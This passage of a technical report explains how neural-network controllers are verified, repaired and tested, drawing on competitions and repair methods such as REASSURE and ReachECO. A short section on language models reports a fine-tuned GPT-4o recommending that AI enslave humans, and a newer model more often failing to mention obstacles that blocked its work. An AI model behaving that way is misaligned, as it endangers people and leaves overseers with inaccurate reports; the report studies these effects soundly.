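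Each step starts from the previous step's overestimate, so the error can build up. In the motor-limited loop, next x = 1.2x + 0.1x³ + u. When x starts within 0.1 of zero, the controller cancels most of the machine's own growth, leaving about 0.3x, so after four steps x is within 0.001 of zero. Interval arithmetic misses this cancellation because it adds the worst case of 1.2x to the worst case of the controller's −0.9x, and the computed distance from zero grows to 0.21, 0.44, 0.94 and then 2.05. Linear bounds that keep x as a symbol through both the controller and the machine would preserve the cancellation, but some error always remains in real systems and can build up.

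Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give the current state of this work. They ran four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, on twelve closed loops with neural controllers. A selection:

| System | State variables | Hidden layers | Time covered | Tools that proved it, and run times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 6 | 5 of 20 neurons | 5 s | all four, 0.12 to 3.2 s |
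| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 6 s | CROWN-Reach, 135 s; CORA, 412 s |
| The same robot, robust training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 6 s | all four, 2.3 to 33 s |
| Quadrotor drone climbing to a set height | 12 | 3 of 64 | 5 s | CORA, 33 s; CROWN-Reach, 58 min |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | 40 s | none |

Nonlinearity alone does not prevent proof. Two tools proved a claim about a highly nonlinear network with three hidden layers, in a control loop with twelve state variables. But the proof covers only five seconds, and only six of the twelve variables vary at the start, each within 0.4 of zero. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 parts, and JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting range a hundred times smaller in each of the six variables.

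The docking spacecraft has only four state variables and fairly simple equations of motion. Simulated runs look stable, but the reachable set that CORA computes "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the safety rule, a speed limit that depends on distance, because no other system in the set has a nonlinear rule. JuliaReach did prove that the rule holds for starting speeds up to half the intended maximum.

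Frequent decisions also make safety harder to prove. A cart that balances a pole gets a new command every 0.02 seconds, so proving a claim about ten seconds of motion takes 500 rounds of approximation. CORA proved such a claim only after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original volume.

The same tools are good at finding failures. VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend, uses nine networks, each with five layers of 20 neurons. In the test, a descending aircraft starts about 130 feet above another and must not come within 100 feet of it vertically for ten seconds. If the aircraft starts out descending at 19.5 feet per second, it stays clear. At 22.5 feet per second, it stays clear if the pilot responds to each advisory with the middle of the permitted accelerations, but not if the pilot chooses the worst one.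 At 25.5 feet per second, it comes too close in both cases. CORA and CROWN-Reach produced each result in under half a second.

A verification result can depend on how often the controller updates its command. Three tools proved that a controller issuing a new command every 0.05 seconds brings a pendulum into its target range. Immrax can only model a controller that acts continuously, and when modeled that way, the same network misses the target. Immrax's other results, including those in the table, also assume that the controller acts continuously.

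The 2026 tools solved essentially the same cases as the 2025 tools, on the same hardware. JuliaReach got much faster, cutting the time for one double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14. All the controllers have at most about a thousand neurons.

### Guarantees for unlimited time

Following the loop step by step supports a claim about only a fixed period, such as five or forty seconds. To remove the time limit, the verifier has to prove a safe zone, as in the earlier proofs, by showing that one step from any state in a region always leads to a state in the same region. Mathematicians call such a region an inductive invariant.

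Interval arithmetic is enough to do this for the two-neuron controller. The claim is that no state between −2 and 2 leads outside that range. The loop behaves the same way on both sides of zero, so the verifier needs to check only the positive half:

| Range of x | Computed range of next x | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | −1.80 to 3.50 | too loose, cut in half |
| 0 to 1 | −0.90 to 1.30 | proved |
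| 1 to 2 | −0.50 to 2.60 | too loose, cut in half |
| 1 to 1.5 | −0.05 to 1.24 | proved |
| 1.5 to 2 | 0.34 to 2.15 | too loose, cut in half |
| 1.5 to 1.75 | 0.56 to 1.36 | proved |
| 1.75 to 2 | 0.91 to 1.93 | proved |

Seven short calculations prove that the machine stays between −2 and 2 forever. Errors cannot build up, because each calculation covers a single step. The proof takes more computation as the claimed range approaches the true limit of about 2.20. Proving the range from −2.19 to 2.19 with the same interval arithmetic would require pieces narrower than 0.013 near the edge.

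In several dimensions, the safe zone is usually a curved region where a Lyapunov function V is below a threshold c, while verifiers work on boxes. The tutorial by Li and colleagues handles this by including the zone in the formula to be verified. For every state in a surrounding box, the verifier must show either that V is at least c, so the state is outside the zone, or that V falls by a fixed fraction in the next step and the next state is still in the box. The same approach works for barrier certificates and for bounded disturbances such as wind.

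How much can be proved, and how quickly, depends heavily on the number of state variables. In 2025 work on stabilising controllers with enlarged safe zones, Li and colleagues trained two neural networks together, a controller and a Lyapunov function. For systems with two state variables, α,β-CROWN finished each proof in about four seconds or less, while an older general-purpose solver took between two minutes and eleven hours. The proof took 21 hours for a cart and pole, which has four variables, and 58 hours for a drone moving in a vertical plane, which has six. The drone proof shows only that no path leaves the zone, not that the drone settles.

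For a full drone with twelve variables, they had no proof. They simulated more than a million paths from inside the supposed zone, and every one settled. Yet longer searches often still found states the simulations had not revealed, where the Lyapunov function did not fall as it should. Such a state prevents a proof, but it does not show that the drone would crash, because the controller may be fine and the Lyapunov function wrong.

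Networks can also serve as barrier functions. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) reports proofs that six such networks are valid barriers, all run on a desktop computer with a modest graphics card. The largest, with 512 neurons in three layers, took under two and a half minutes and 9,142 regions. A barrier for a cart and pole, with 128 neurons, took 36 minutes and about three million regions, 331 times as many. In this comparison, the system mattered far more than the size of the network. Where the machine has a control input, the proof shows that there is always a permitted action that keeps it safe, but a separate controller still has to choose that action.

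Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, assembled nine common control tasks, called Cersyve-9, and verified safe zones for all of them. The tasks have between two and six state variables, and the networks from this set used in the VNN-COMP competition have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters. Unlike most tests in the competition, the Cersyve tests require the property to hold everywhere in a bounded state space, which is necessary for claiming that a whole region is safe.

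After a targeted fix to a controller of this size, a developer can go beyond replaying the original failure and run the verifier again on the whole region. A new proof is needed because any change to the network invalidates the old one. The verifier takes between seconds and days, and it can find a new failure far from the one that prompted the fix.

Verification time depends partly on how the developer trained the network. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the obstacle-avoiding robot's controller after ordinary training and 2.3 seconds after training on whole sets of states. The tutorial reports a similar effect for a drone, whose controller was five times faster to verify when trained with the verifier's bounds than when trained on counterexamples.

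### The first obstacle: network size

A large driving or language model has millions or billions of parameters. Verifiers can at least take networks at the lower end of this range as input. VNN-COMP 2026 included an image classifier with 138 million parameters and image generators with up to 68 million. But computing bounds once for a large network is much easier than getting a useful answer, because the bounds loosen from layer to layer and more neurons need cutting.

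A test set that Kaulen contributed to the competition shows the effect in image classifiers. Kaulen trained two networks to recognise small photographs and used α,β-CROWN to check whether any change of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in each pixel could alter the answer. The wider network was more accurate, at 85.4% against 83.5%. But the verifier could certify only 60.3% of the wider network's answers, against 66.0% of the narrower one's, and ran out of time on 14.3% of the images, against 6.6%. These figures don't show which network is more robust, because the wider one would lead by 74.6% to 72.6% if every undecided image were safe.

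Transformers, the design behind language models, are even harder to verify. The two in the competition have two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. Their designers cut them down to make verification feasible, and they classify only about 60% of images correctly.

Faster verifiers could reduce this obstacle, and AI is already helping to write them. Bak and Wehbe of Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build a verifier called vibecheck in two months. It came second out of 13 tools, behind α,β-CROWN.

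A faster verifier is useful only if its results can be trusted. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a right one, and one of its test sets contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. A stronger safeguard is a verifier that writes out its proof for a separate program to check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports a method that makes such proofs 37% to 82% smaller and speeds up checking by 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to the verifier's run time. With such a checker, a mistake by an AI that writes proofs would waste time but not produce a false certificate.

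Even a perfect verifier cannot prove a false claim. When Kaulen allowed pixel changes of up to 8/255, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on only 1.3% of the images for the narrower network. It certified 35.5%, although the network classified 57.2% correctly. For at least 20% of all the images, then, the network gives the right answer but a small change to the pixels makes it wrong. More computing power would only find such failures sooner, so the developer would have to change the network or make a weaker claim.

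### The second obstacle: the number of variables

Halving the range of each of twelve state variables once produces 4,096 pieces, so even a verifier a thousand times faster could not make one extra cut in every direction in the same time. The image classifier with 138 million adjustable numbers has 150,528 inputs, and halving the range of each once would produce a number of pieces with more than 45,000 digits.

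Verifiers therefore split the problem by whether individual neurons are on or off, rather than pixel by pixel, and they keep the region of inputs very small. In one VNN-COMP test set, the task is to determine whether a robot's classifier still recognises an object after the camera moves by around 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees. A proof over such a range gives very little assurance about a car that moves several metres between decisions.

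A street adds a further difficulty because the number of cars and pedestrians changes from moment to moment, so the state does not have a fixed number of variables.

Where a system has structure, that structure can reduce this obstacle. The certified safe zones for neural loops with more than 50 state variables show that a large number of variables alone does not rule out proof. Another VNN-COMP test set has an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. Its designers added a second network, which feeds the controller a camera image generated from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier then covers four inputs instead of thousands of pixels.

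AI could help find such structure, or propose a Lyapunov function that needs fewer cuts, and the verifier would check each proposal. Neither faster hardware nor AI can provide a method that is quick on every network unless all NP-complete problems have fast solutions, which most computer scientists doubt.

### The third obstacle: describing the property and the world

A verifier needs a formula for what must never happen. VerticalCAS has one because "within 100 feet vertically" is an inequality in a variable that the system tracks. But nobody has a formula for which pixels show a child, so nobody can write the claim that a camera-based car always brakes for children in a form that a verifier could prove.

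The usual substitute is to start from an image with a known label and prove that small changes to its pixels don't change the network's answer. The competition's object-detection test, for example, requires that at least one predicted box still locate the same object after any small disturbance to the image. Such a proof covers only small changes to images that someone has already labelled, so it doesn't cover a new scene, such as a child in a new coat on a different street.

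The taxiway method replaces the missing formula with a network that generates images. The proof covers every image this network can generate within the stated ranges. If the network never generates a wet taxiway at sunset, the proof does not cover that case. Only comparison with real camera images can show whether the generated images resemble them.

Language tasks have the same gap. One VNN-COMP test set concerns a chatbot that must recognise when someone asks whether it is human. Its designers took known versions of the question, made variations of each, and used a language model to convert these into points in a 30-dimensional space. They then drew the smallest box around each group of points. The verifier checks whether a small network classifies every point in a box correctly. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the points, or any wording that falls outside the boxes.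 Much of the space inside the boxes may not match any sentence.

The developer must also describe how the surroundings behave. For a drone, that means equations of motion and a maximum wind speed. For a self-driving car, it also means what pedestrians and other drivers might do. The car may have to drive very slowly past every pavement if the developer assumes that people could make any movement they are physically capable of, but if the developer assumes that they behave normally, the proof doesn't cover a crash like the one in San Francisco.

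Faster verifiers do not remove this obstacle, because they need a formula that someone has already written, and so does an AI that writes proofs. An AI could also draft the formulas, perhaps better than people have, but checking whether a formula correctly identifies the children on a real street takes observation and testing, which leave the same uncertainty about untested cases.

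## Making the fix, and what it changes elsewhere

A developer can make a targeted fix to a driving network without being able to prove anything about the network as a whole. But few of the network's parameters affect only one situation, so the fix usually also changes how the network responds to inputs that nobody has tested.

### Why a small change spreads

Consider a network with two inputs, a and b, and a single neuron:

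y = w × ReLU(a + b).

With w = 1, the output at (1, 0) is 1. If the right answer is 2, raising w to 2 corrects the output, and the network passes when that input is replayed. The same fix changes the output at (5, 5) from 10 to 20. A developer who doesn't test (5, 5) won't know that its output changed or which value is right. The output doubles wherever a + b is positive, which is half of all possible inputs, and the change gets larger as a + b grows.

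Other corrections pass the same replay, so the replay can't be used to choose between them. Adding a constant, y = ReLU(a + b + 1), also gives 2 at (1, 0), and it raises the output at (5, 5) only to 11. But it turns the neuron on at inputs such as (0, −0.5), where it used to be off.

Changing a weight inside the neuron alters the slopes of the network's linear pieces and also moves the boundaries between them. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) call this coupling in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*. In y = ReLU(va + b), for example, raising v from 1 to 2 again corrects the output at (1, 0). At (5, 5) the output rises from 10 to 15 because the slope is steeper. At (−2, 3) it falls from 1 to 0 because the neuron switches off, and at (2, −3) it rises from 0 to 1 because the neuron switches on. In a deep network, the later layers receive the altered values, so their neurons switch at different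 inputs too.

### Ways to make the change

Fine-tuning continues the network's training on a small set of examples that includes the failures. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried it on SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters. Limited to nine kinds of object, the network correctly classified 93.6% of ordinary photos but only 18.6% of 752 photos that commonly fool such networks. Fine-tuning it until it got all 752 right took between one and three hours, and accuracy on the ordinary photos fell by 13 to 15 percentage points. When they instead adjusted only one layer, penalised large changes and stopped early, accuracy on the ordinary photos did not fall, but accuracy on the difficult ones stayed at about 19%.

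Retraining on the original data plus the failures protects old behaviour better than fine-tuning on the failures alone. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) compared the two methods for correcting 100 misclassified digits in a network that classified 98.0% of its test digits correctly. Accuracy was 99.0% after retraining and 81.9% after fine-tuning. However, retraining takes much longer, and a developer who bought the network from someone else may not have the original data.

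Even a small edit to selected weights can greatly change a network's behaviour elsewhere, just as adding 1 to w moved the output at (5, 5) by 10. Fu and Li tested one method that uses a verifier to find the smallest change to the last layer that corrects the chosen answers. They used it to remove a watermark from a digit-reading network with one hidden layer of 150 neurons. The watermark was a set of images for which the owner had trained the network to give particular answers. Changing the answers for five of these images cut the network's accuracy on ordinary digits from 96.8% to 57.1%. Changing them for 25 images cut it to 6.7%, which is worse than guessing.

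A developer can instead leave every weight unchanged and add a patch, a component that is active only near the failure. In the two-input example, a patch could add 1 where a + b equals 1 and fade to 0 as the sum reaches 0.9 or 1.1. This doesn't affect the output at (5, 5), but it still changes the output at (−4, 5), where the sum is also 1. To confine the patch to a small area around (1, 0), the developer needs a condition for each side of that area, and with thousands of inputs, the area can have a great many sides.

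The last option is to change the code around the network, as Cruise did with its collision software. Engineers can read such code and see when it applies. However, a rule such as "stay put after hitting a person" depends on another component to recognise the person, so it fails when that component does. Changes to ordinary software can also cause regressions, one of which led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses.

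### Side effects in language models

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow task can change its answers on seemingly unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, for example recommending that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. Testing only the fine-tuned model's code would have missed this change. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for the same kind of code for a security class, so the side effects depended on the context of the examples as well as on the behaviour they trained.

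A new version of a model can also improve on one measure and get worse on another. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It also reported that the new model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file.

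OpenAI compared two whole releases, so its results do not show what caused the omissions. The company reported that adding instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduces the omissions. These instructions are outside the model, so they help only where they are present.

### Proving the new output

Some methods come with a proof that the repaired network gives the right output at the chosen inputs. This is difficult to prove because neurons switch on and off as the weights change, so the output does not change in proportion to the weights. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this problem by running two copies of the network. The original determines which neurons are on, and the developer edits only the second copy, which uses that on-off pattern to compute the output. The pattern for any given input then stays fixed, so the output changes in proportion to the changes in any one layer.

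A requirement such as "the score for *squirrel* must be at least as high as every other score" becomes a set of linear inequalities in the weight changes. Linear programming, a fast, standard technique, finds the smallest change that satisfies all of them, or proves that no change to that layer can. For SqueezeNet and all 752 photos, the method found a solution in seven of ten layers, proved that none existed in two, and ran out of time on one. The best of these repairs took eight and a half minutes and lowered accuracy on ordinary photos by 5.3 points. Sotoudeh and Thakur chose the best layer by measuring this loss, which was much larger for repairs to the early layers.

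Using two copies has a drawback for controllers. Fu and Li point out that this kind of repair makes the network discontinuous. Suppose the developer changes v from 1 to 2 in the edited copy of y = ReLU(va + b), while the original copy still switches the neuron on where a + b is positive. Near (a, b) = (1, −1), the output is close to 2 − 1 = 1 where a + b is positive and 0 where it is negative. In a car, a tiny change in what the camera sees could then produce a sudden change in steering.

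The same method can cover infinitely many inputs. If the network's output meets a linear requirement at every corner of a region where the network is linear, it meets that requirement throughout the region. Sotoudeh and Thakur used this on a digit-reading network with 88,010 parameters that failed on foggy images. For each of 100 digits, they required the right answer on every blend of the clear and foggy images, which reduced to requirements at 16,024 points in total. This guarantee covers intermediate fog strengths, where Ghalan and colleagues found the largest steering errors in their own networks.

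Accuracy on 10,000 other foggy digits rose from 19.5% to 65.5%, while accuracy on clear ones fell by 5.9 points. Fine-tuning with well-chosen settings did better on average, reaching 79.5% in fog and losing 3.2 points on clear digits, but it gave no guarantee for the blends between its sampled points. With other settings, fine-tuning lowered accuracy on clear digits by 31.4 points. The proof covers only the 100 chosen lines, so it doesn't show which method works better on other images.

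Sotoudeh and Thakur also repaired one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which has 13,350 parameters and was known to violate a safety property. The property covers a region of the five-dimensional input space, but they could compute the linear pieces only on two-dimensional slices, so they repaired ten slices. They then checked two sets of 5,466 points outside those slices, one where the original network had been right at every point and one where it had been wrong at every point.

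| Method | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, still wrong | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provable repair | 0 | 290 | 21 seconds |
| Fine-tuning | 650 | 216 | stopped after 78 minutes |

Provable repair did far less damage here. But 290 errors remained, so the network still violated the safety property, even though the proof for the ten slices was correct.

Newer methods handle larger regions. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, report that a leading earlier method needed over 10,000 seconds and 200 GB of memory for a region with 16 dimensions. Their method, ProRepair, finds a small box of internal values that the network's later layers turn into the right answer, then adjusts the early layers so that the faulty inputs produce values inside that box. A verifier checks the whole region, and the program splits any part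 that fails and corrects it separately. ProRepair fixed all 36 violations of safety properties in its tests, while the best earlier method fixed 8.

### A patch for one linear piece

Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, adds a patch that is confined to the linear piece containing the failure. It has two components. One is a linear correction p, which linear programming makes as small as possible. The other is a function g that equals 1 on the faulty piece and drops quickly to 0 outside it. The patch adds

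ReLU(p + Kg − K) − ReLU(−p + Kg − K)

to the network's output, where K is at least as large as p ever gets. On the faulty piece g is 1, so the K terms cancel and the patch adds exactly p. Where g is 0, both neurons are off and the patch adds nothing.

Fu and Li illustrate this with a network that must keep its output between 0 and 2 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂).

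Where both neurons are on, y = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which reaches 3 at (1, 1). The correction in their paper, −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, brings this down to 2. But at (0.2, 0.4), another corner of the same linear piece, it lowers the output from 0 to −0.3, which is below the lower limit. The correction 0.25 − 1.25x₁ keeps the output within the limits at every corner, and its maximum size is no larger. The error in the example does not affect the method, but it shows how easily a correction at one point can cause a failure at another, even in a network with two neurons.

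Linear pieces that do not touch the patched one keep exactly the same output. Neighbouring pieces change slightly near the border, because g must fall to 0 gradually to avoid a jump. Fu and Li prove that if g is steep enough, every neighbouring piece that met the requirement before the patch will still meet it.

REASSURE was tested on a simplified network related to ACAS Xu, with three inputs and about 3,000 parameters. It corrected all 87 faulty pieces and broke none of the 79 correct pieces in the mirror-image situation, where the other aircraft comes from the opposite side. Each patch added 66 parameters on average. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method also corrected all 87, but it reduced accuracy on the training data from 97.9% to 85.6%.

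A patch this narrow does little for similar failures. In the digit-reading test, REASSURE raised accuracy from 98.0% to 98.1% after patching 10 misread test images, to 98.5% after 50 and to 99.0% after 100. The test set has 10,000 images, so each gain matches the number of images patched. The linear piece around a single image is probably too small to contain any other real image. If a developer patches one crash scene this way, a slightly different scene will probably still fail.

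The largest network in these tests was an image classifier with about 60 million parameters. Fu and Li attached its patch to a late layer, where there are fewer values. The patch then acts within a small region of those internal values, and a very different photo might produce values in the same region. After corrections for 50 photos, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 81.3%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 66.9%. The proof covers the answers for those 50 photos. Most current language models have billions of parameters, and their developers usually want to change a kind of behaviour, which is harder to specify than the label of a photo.

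### A correct action is not a safe path

All these proofs concern what a network outputs for a given input. In a closed loop, the action that makes a crash unavoidable may come well before the crash. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) study this with a simple model of cruise control in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*. A car approaches another that drives at constant speed. The state consists of the gap and the closing speed, and the controller chooses an acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The strongest braking is 100 m/s², about ten times that of an ordinary car.

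Suppose the gap is 9 metres and the car is closing at 40 metres per second. Full braking would stop it closing after 8 metres, with 1 metre to spare. If the controller coasts for one step instead, the gap shrinks to 5 metres. Full braking from there leaves 1.5 metres after one step, and the car crashes during the next. A developer could repair the network at 5 metres and prove that it now brakes as hard as possible, which is the best available action, but the car would still crash. The repair has to change the decision at 9 metres, before anything has gone wrong.

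*Safe-by-Repair*, by Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry, addresses part of this problem. The method starts with a controller proven to stay safe for a fixed number of steps from a certain set of states. It then takes one state outside that set from which the next step is unsafe, and corrects the controller's action there while preserving the original proof.

This method works only for networks that compute just minimums and maximums of linear formulas, so the formula in use at the failing state is easy to find and change. The method limits how far the formula can change, so that paths from the proved set still avoid harm, and ensures that the network still selects the corrected formula at the failing state. Santa Cruz and colleagues applied it to a model of a four-wheel car. The old proof still holds after the repair, but the new guarantee at the failing state covers only one step. In the cruise-control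 example, full braking at 5 metres would satisfy that guarantee.

### Searching backwards from a failed check

Kresse and colleagues' method, ReachECO, repairs the path. It applies to controllers that divide the state space into a grid of cells and use one fixed action in each cell. The ones they trained are circuits of small lookup tables, with two layers of 128 tables for cruise control. Because the action within a cell is constant, the verifier doesn't have to approximate the controller and only needs to bound how the machine moves. The repair goes as follows:

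1. Starting from all permitted starting states, the verifier computes the reachable set step by step, including the moments between decisions.
2. If part of that set could enter an unsafe state, the program tries other actions just before the failure.
3. If none of them works, it goes back one step and looks for actions that stay safe for two steps, then three, and so on. It also records states from which no available action avoids harm, so that later searches can rule them out at once.
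4. Each successful search produces a list of acceptable actions for the cells involved. A solver picks one action per cell that satisfies all the lists, preferring actions close to the original ones. If two lists conflict, the search goes back further.
5. The verifier checks the changed controller again from the earliest step that the change could affect.

The last step is necessary because, although the patch leaves the action in every other cell unchanged, a car that brakes earlier reaches different cells afterwards.

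The program stops when the reachable set no longer grows, which proves safety for unlimited time, or when it has covered a fixed number of steps. It can also return "unknown". Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller the program certifies is safe under the model. They also prove that the program finds a repair whenever one exists among the actions it tries, as long as the verifier's bounds are tight enough to confirm the repair and the solver does not run out of time.

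The cruise control experiment compared ReachECO with several kinds of fine-tuning and with REASSURE. Some of these methods require the exact boundary beyond which a crash is unavoidable, while others require only the rule that the gap must stay above zero.

| Method | Information given | States with a changed action | Time | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | exact boundary | 8.2% | 2 s | yes |
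| Fine-tuning, same type of controller | exact boundary | 96.9% | 25 s | yes |
| Fine-tuning, ReLU network | exact boundary | 47.8% | 1,760 s | yes |
| REASSURE, ReLU network | exact boundary | 1.2% | 88 s, repair only | no |
| ReachECO | gap above zero | 12.6% | 19 s | yes |
| Fine-tuning, ReLU network | gap above zero | 41.4% | 47 s | no |

Fine-tuning produced a certificate when the developers knew the exact boundary and repeated the training until a verifier passed the result, but it changed almost every action of the grid controller. When they knew only that the gap must stay above zero, every fine-tuned version they checked still crashed from some starting states. REASSURE changed the least, but the verifier could not handle the patched network, so that network has no certificate and may or may not be safe.

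The percentages count every change, however small. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average change with the exact boundary was 0.036 for ReachECO and 0.324 for fine-tuning the same grid controllers. It was also 0.036 for the fine-tuned ReLU network, but spread over many more states. Before the repair, the ReLU network had crashed in 12.7% of test runs, and the five grid controllers in 12% to 33%. The fairest comparison is therefore between ReachECO and fine-tuning on the grid controllers, because both methods started from the same ones.

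After ReachECO's repair with the exact boundary, none of the grid controllers crashed in 1,000 runs each, and their average score rose from 2,434 to 3,861. Much of that gain probably comes from avoiding the heavy penalty for a crash.

The backward search takes much more computation when the fatal decision comes early. For starting gaps of up to 100 metres, it had to look at least 11 steps ahead. With 11 possible actions per step, 11 steps allow up to 11¹¹, or about 285 billion, sequences. In the run without the exact boundary, Kresse and colleagues avoided this by trying only full braking. Full braking is an obvious fallback for a car following another in a single lane, but on a street there may be no action that is always right, as Cruise found when its car pulled out of traffic after a collision.

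Their second test used the docking spacecraft from the verification competition. They trained three grid controllers for it, with two layers of 1,024 lookup tables each. All three got a certificate that they obey the speed limit until they dock, from a larger starting region than the competition's. This took 15 to 65 minutes per controller. One needed no changes. Before any changes, the worst broke the limit in about a quarter of sampled runs, and the program changed 3,309 of that controller's roughly 690 million cells. The competition's own neural controller still has no certificate, so part of this success comes from choosing a controller that is easier to check.

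In the third test, Car2D, a car must steer around two obstacles. The car's state is four numbers, for position, heading and speed, and the grid has 40,000 cells. The original controller had no unsafe event in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier could not certify it because the computed reachable set included an unsafe state at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the new controller passed verification.

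The sampled runs had almost never visited several of those cells. Kresse and colleagues caution that the cells may correspond to rare failures that the 1,000 runs missed, or that the verifier's bounds may be so loose that they include states the car can never reach. In the second case, the repair corrected a failure that did not exist. A simulated run that starts from a permitted state, enters one of the cells and hits an obstacle would prove that the danger was real, but more runs without a crash would not prove that it wasn't. The developer can accept the 39 changes without knowing which explanation is right, because the certificate holds in both cases and the downside is small.

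All three systems have two to four state variables and known equations of motion. At the docking controllers' grid spacing, a grid for a drone with twelve state variables would have about 3 × 10²⁶ cells. The program can skip cells that the machine can't reach, but Kresse and colleagues still call higher dimensions the most important challenge ahead.

### Repairing the certificate

When a new obstacle invalidates a barrier certificate, Lv and colleagues repair it only around the obstacle. They draw a box that extends past the obstacle on each side by twice the obstacle's width, and keep the old controller and barrier function outside the box.

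Inside the box, the method first keeps the controller too and uses linear programming to recompute only the last layer of the old barrier function, which is itself a neural network. The linear program checks the conditions at a grid of points, with margins wide enough to cover the states in between. If this fails, the method also adjusts the controller inside the box, and if that fails, it trains a new controller and barrier function for the box alone.

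Each of the two barrier functions is valid on its own side of the border, but a path could start with a safe value under one and get an unsafe value under the other when it crosses. The program therefore computes which states can cross in either direction and checks that the barrier value stays at or below zero when they do.

Lv and colleagues tried this on four small control tasks, including a pendulum and a car on a hill, and added five obstacles to each, one after another. The local repair succeeded in all 20 cases. Repairs for the first obstacle in each task took between 50 seconds and 16 minutes, and later ones took between 11 and 86 seconds. Retraining the whole controller and certificate succeeded in only three cases within the two-hour limit. The reported average speed-up of 17.3 times comes from those three cases, with individual speed-ups of about 22, 26 and 3.5 times.

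After five obstacles, the repaired controllers scored 16.2% lower on average than the originals. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, because going around obstacles takes more time or energy.

The size of the box also affects whether the repair works. When Lv and colleagues shrank the margin around the obstacle to 60% of its default width, the repair failed in all four tasks, perhaps because the machine had too little room to turn away. Keeping a fix as local as possible can therefore make it impossible. When the researchers widened the margin to 140%, the pendulum needed 14 minutes of local retraining, whereas the repair at the default margin had taken less than 15 seconds. The method also takes the obstacle's position and the machine's equations as given, so the new certificate is only as reliable as the sensors that located the obstacle.

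## Testing the fixed model in simulation

When no verifier can certify a fixed network, the developer has to run the network to find out what the fix changed. Developers usually replay the failure first, then vary its details, rerun older cases, and search for new failures. A network can do well in these tests and still be unsafe, as happened with one that drives a car on a simulated highway.

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) tested a network with two layers of 256 neurons that tells a car to brake, hold its speed or accelerate. The network had no crashes in 1,000 simulated runs. A verifier then ran for 3.6 hours on the case with one car ahead and found 14,917 regions of states in which the network's choice was unsafe. Simulating from those regions produced 538 crashes. The original runs had missed these crashes largely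 because the other cars in the simulator rarely or never braked. When Prebet and colleagues made the other cars brake more often, the same network crashed in 99.6% of 1,000 runs.

The researchers then trained a smaller network in traffic where the car ahead sometimes made an emergency stop. It passed all 1,000 simulated runs in this braking traffic. The verifier, now allowing up to five cars, found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations started from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in the original traffic and 8,713 in the braking traffic. The simulator seems to start its runs from a small part of the permitted states, so even the corrected test never reached most of the dangerous states.

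### Replaying the failure

A replay has to start at the right moment. *X-World 1.6* (2026), a learned driving simulator, starts each run with a stretch of the recording from before the event, which gives the network time to perceive, decide and respond. If the run starts too late, no action can prevent the crash, as in the cruise-control example, where the car was already 5 metres behind another. If it starts too early, the changed software may slow down at the previous junction and reach the crossing after the pedestrian has gone, so the replay passes without testing the fix.

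The same software can also pass one run and fail the next. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a small model car around an indoor track with two obstacles. One of its driving systems failed in four of eight real runs on the same course. Software that still has a fault that appears in half of all runs will pass a single replay half the time, but seven in a row less than 1% of the time. Developers should therefore run the old and new versions repeatedly from the same start and compare how often each fails.

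### Why recorded road users are not enough

The least demanding check is to feed the recorded camera images to the new software and examine its decisions. This leaves out the closed loop, in which each decision affects the images that come next. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving, also notes this weakness. *WorldOcc* (2026) reports that scores from such checks, such as the distance between the planned path and the recorded one, correlate poorly with results from closed-loop runs.

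Suppose the developer lets the fixed model drive the car in simulation but replays the recorded movements of everyone else. In the recording, the car travels at 10 m/s with another car 15 metres behind it at the same speed. In the simulation, the fixed model brakes at 5 m/s² and stops the car after two seconds and 10 metres. The car behind keeps going, because the car ahead never braked in the recording, and hits it after 2.5 seconds. A real driver would have reacted, so this failure is a false alarm.

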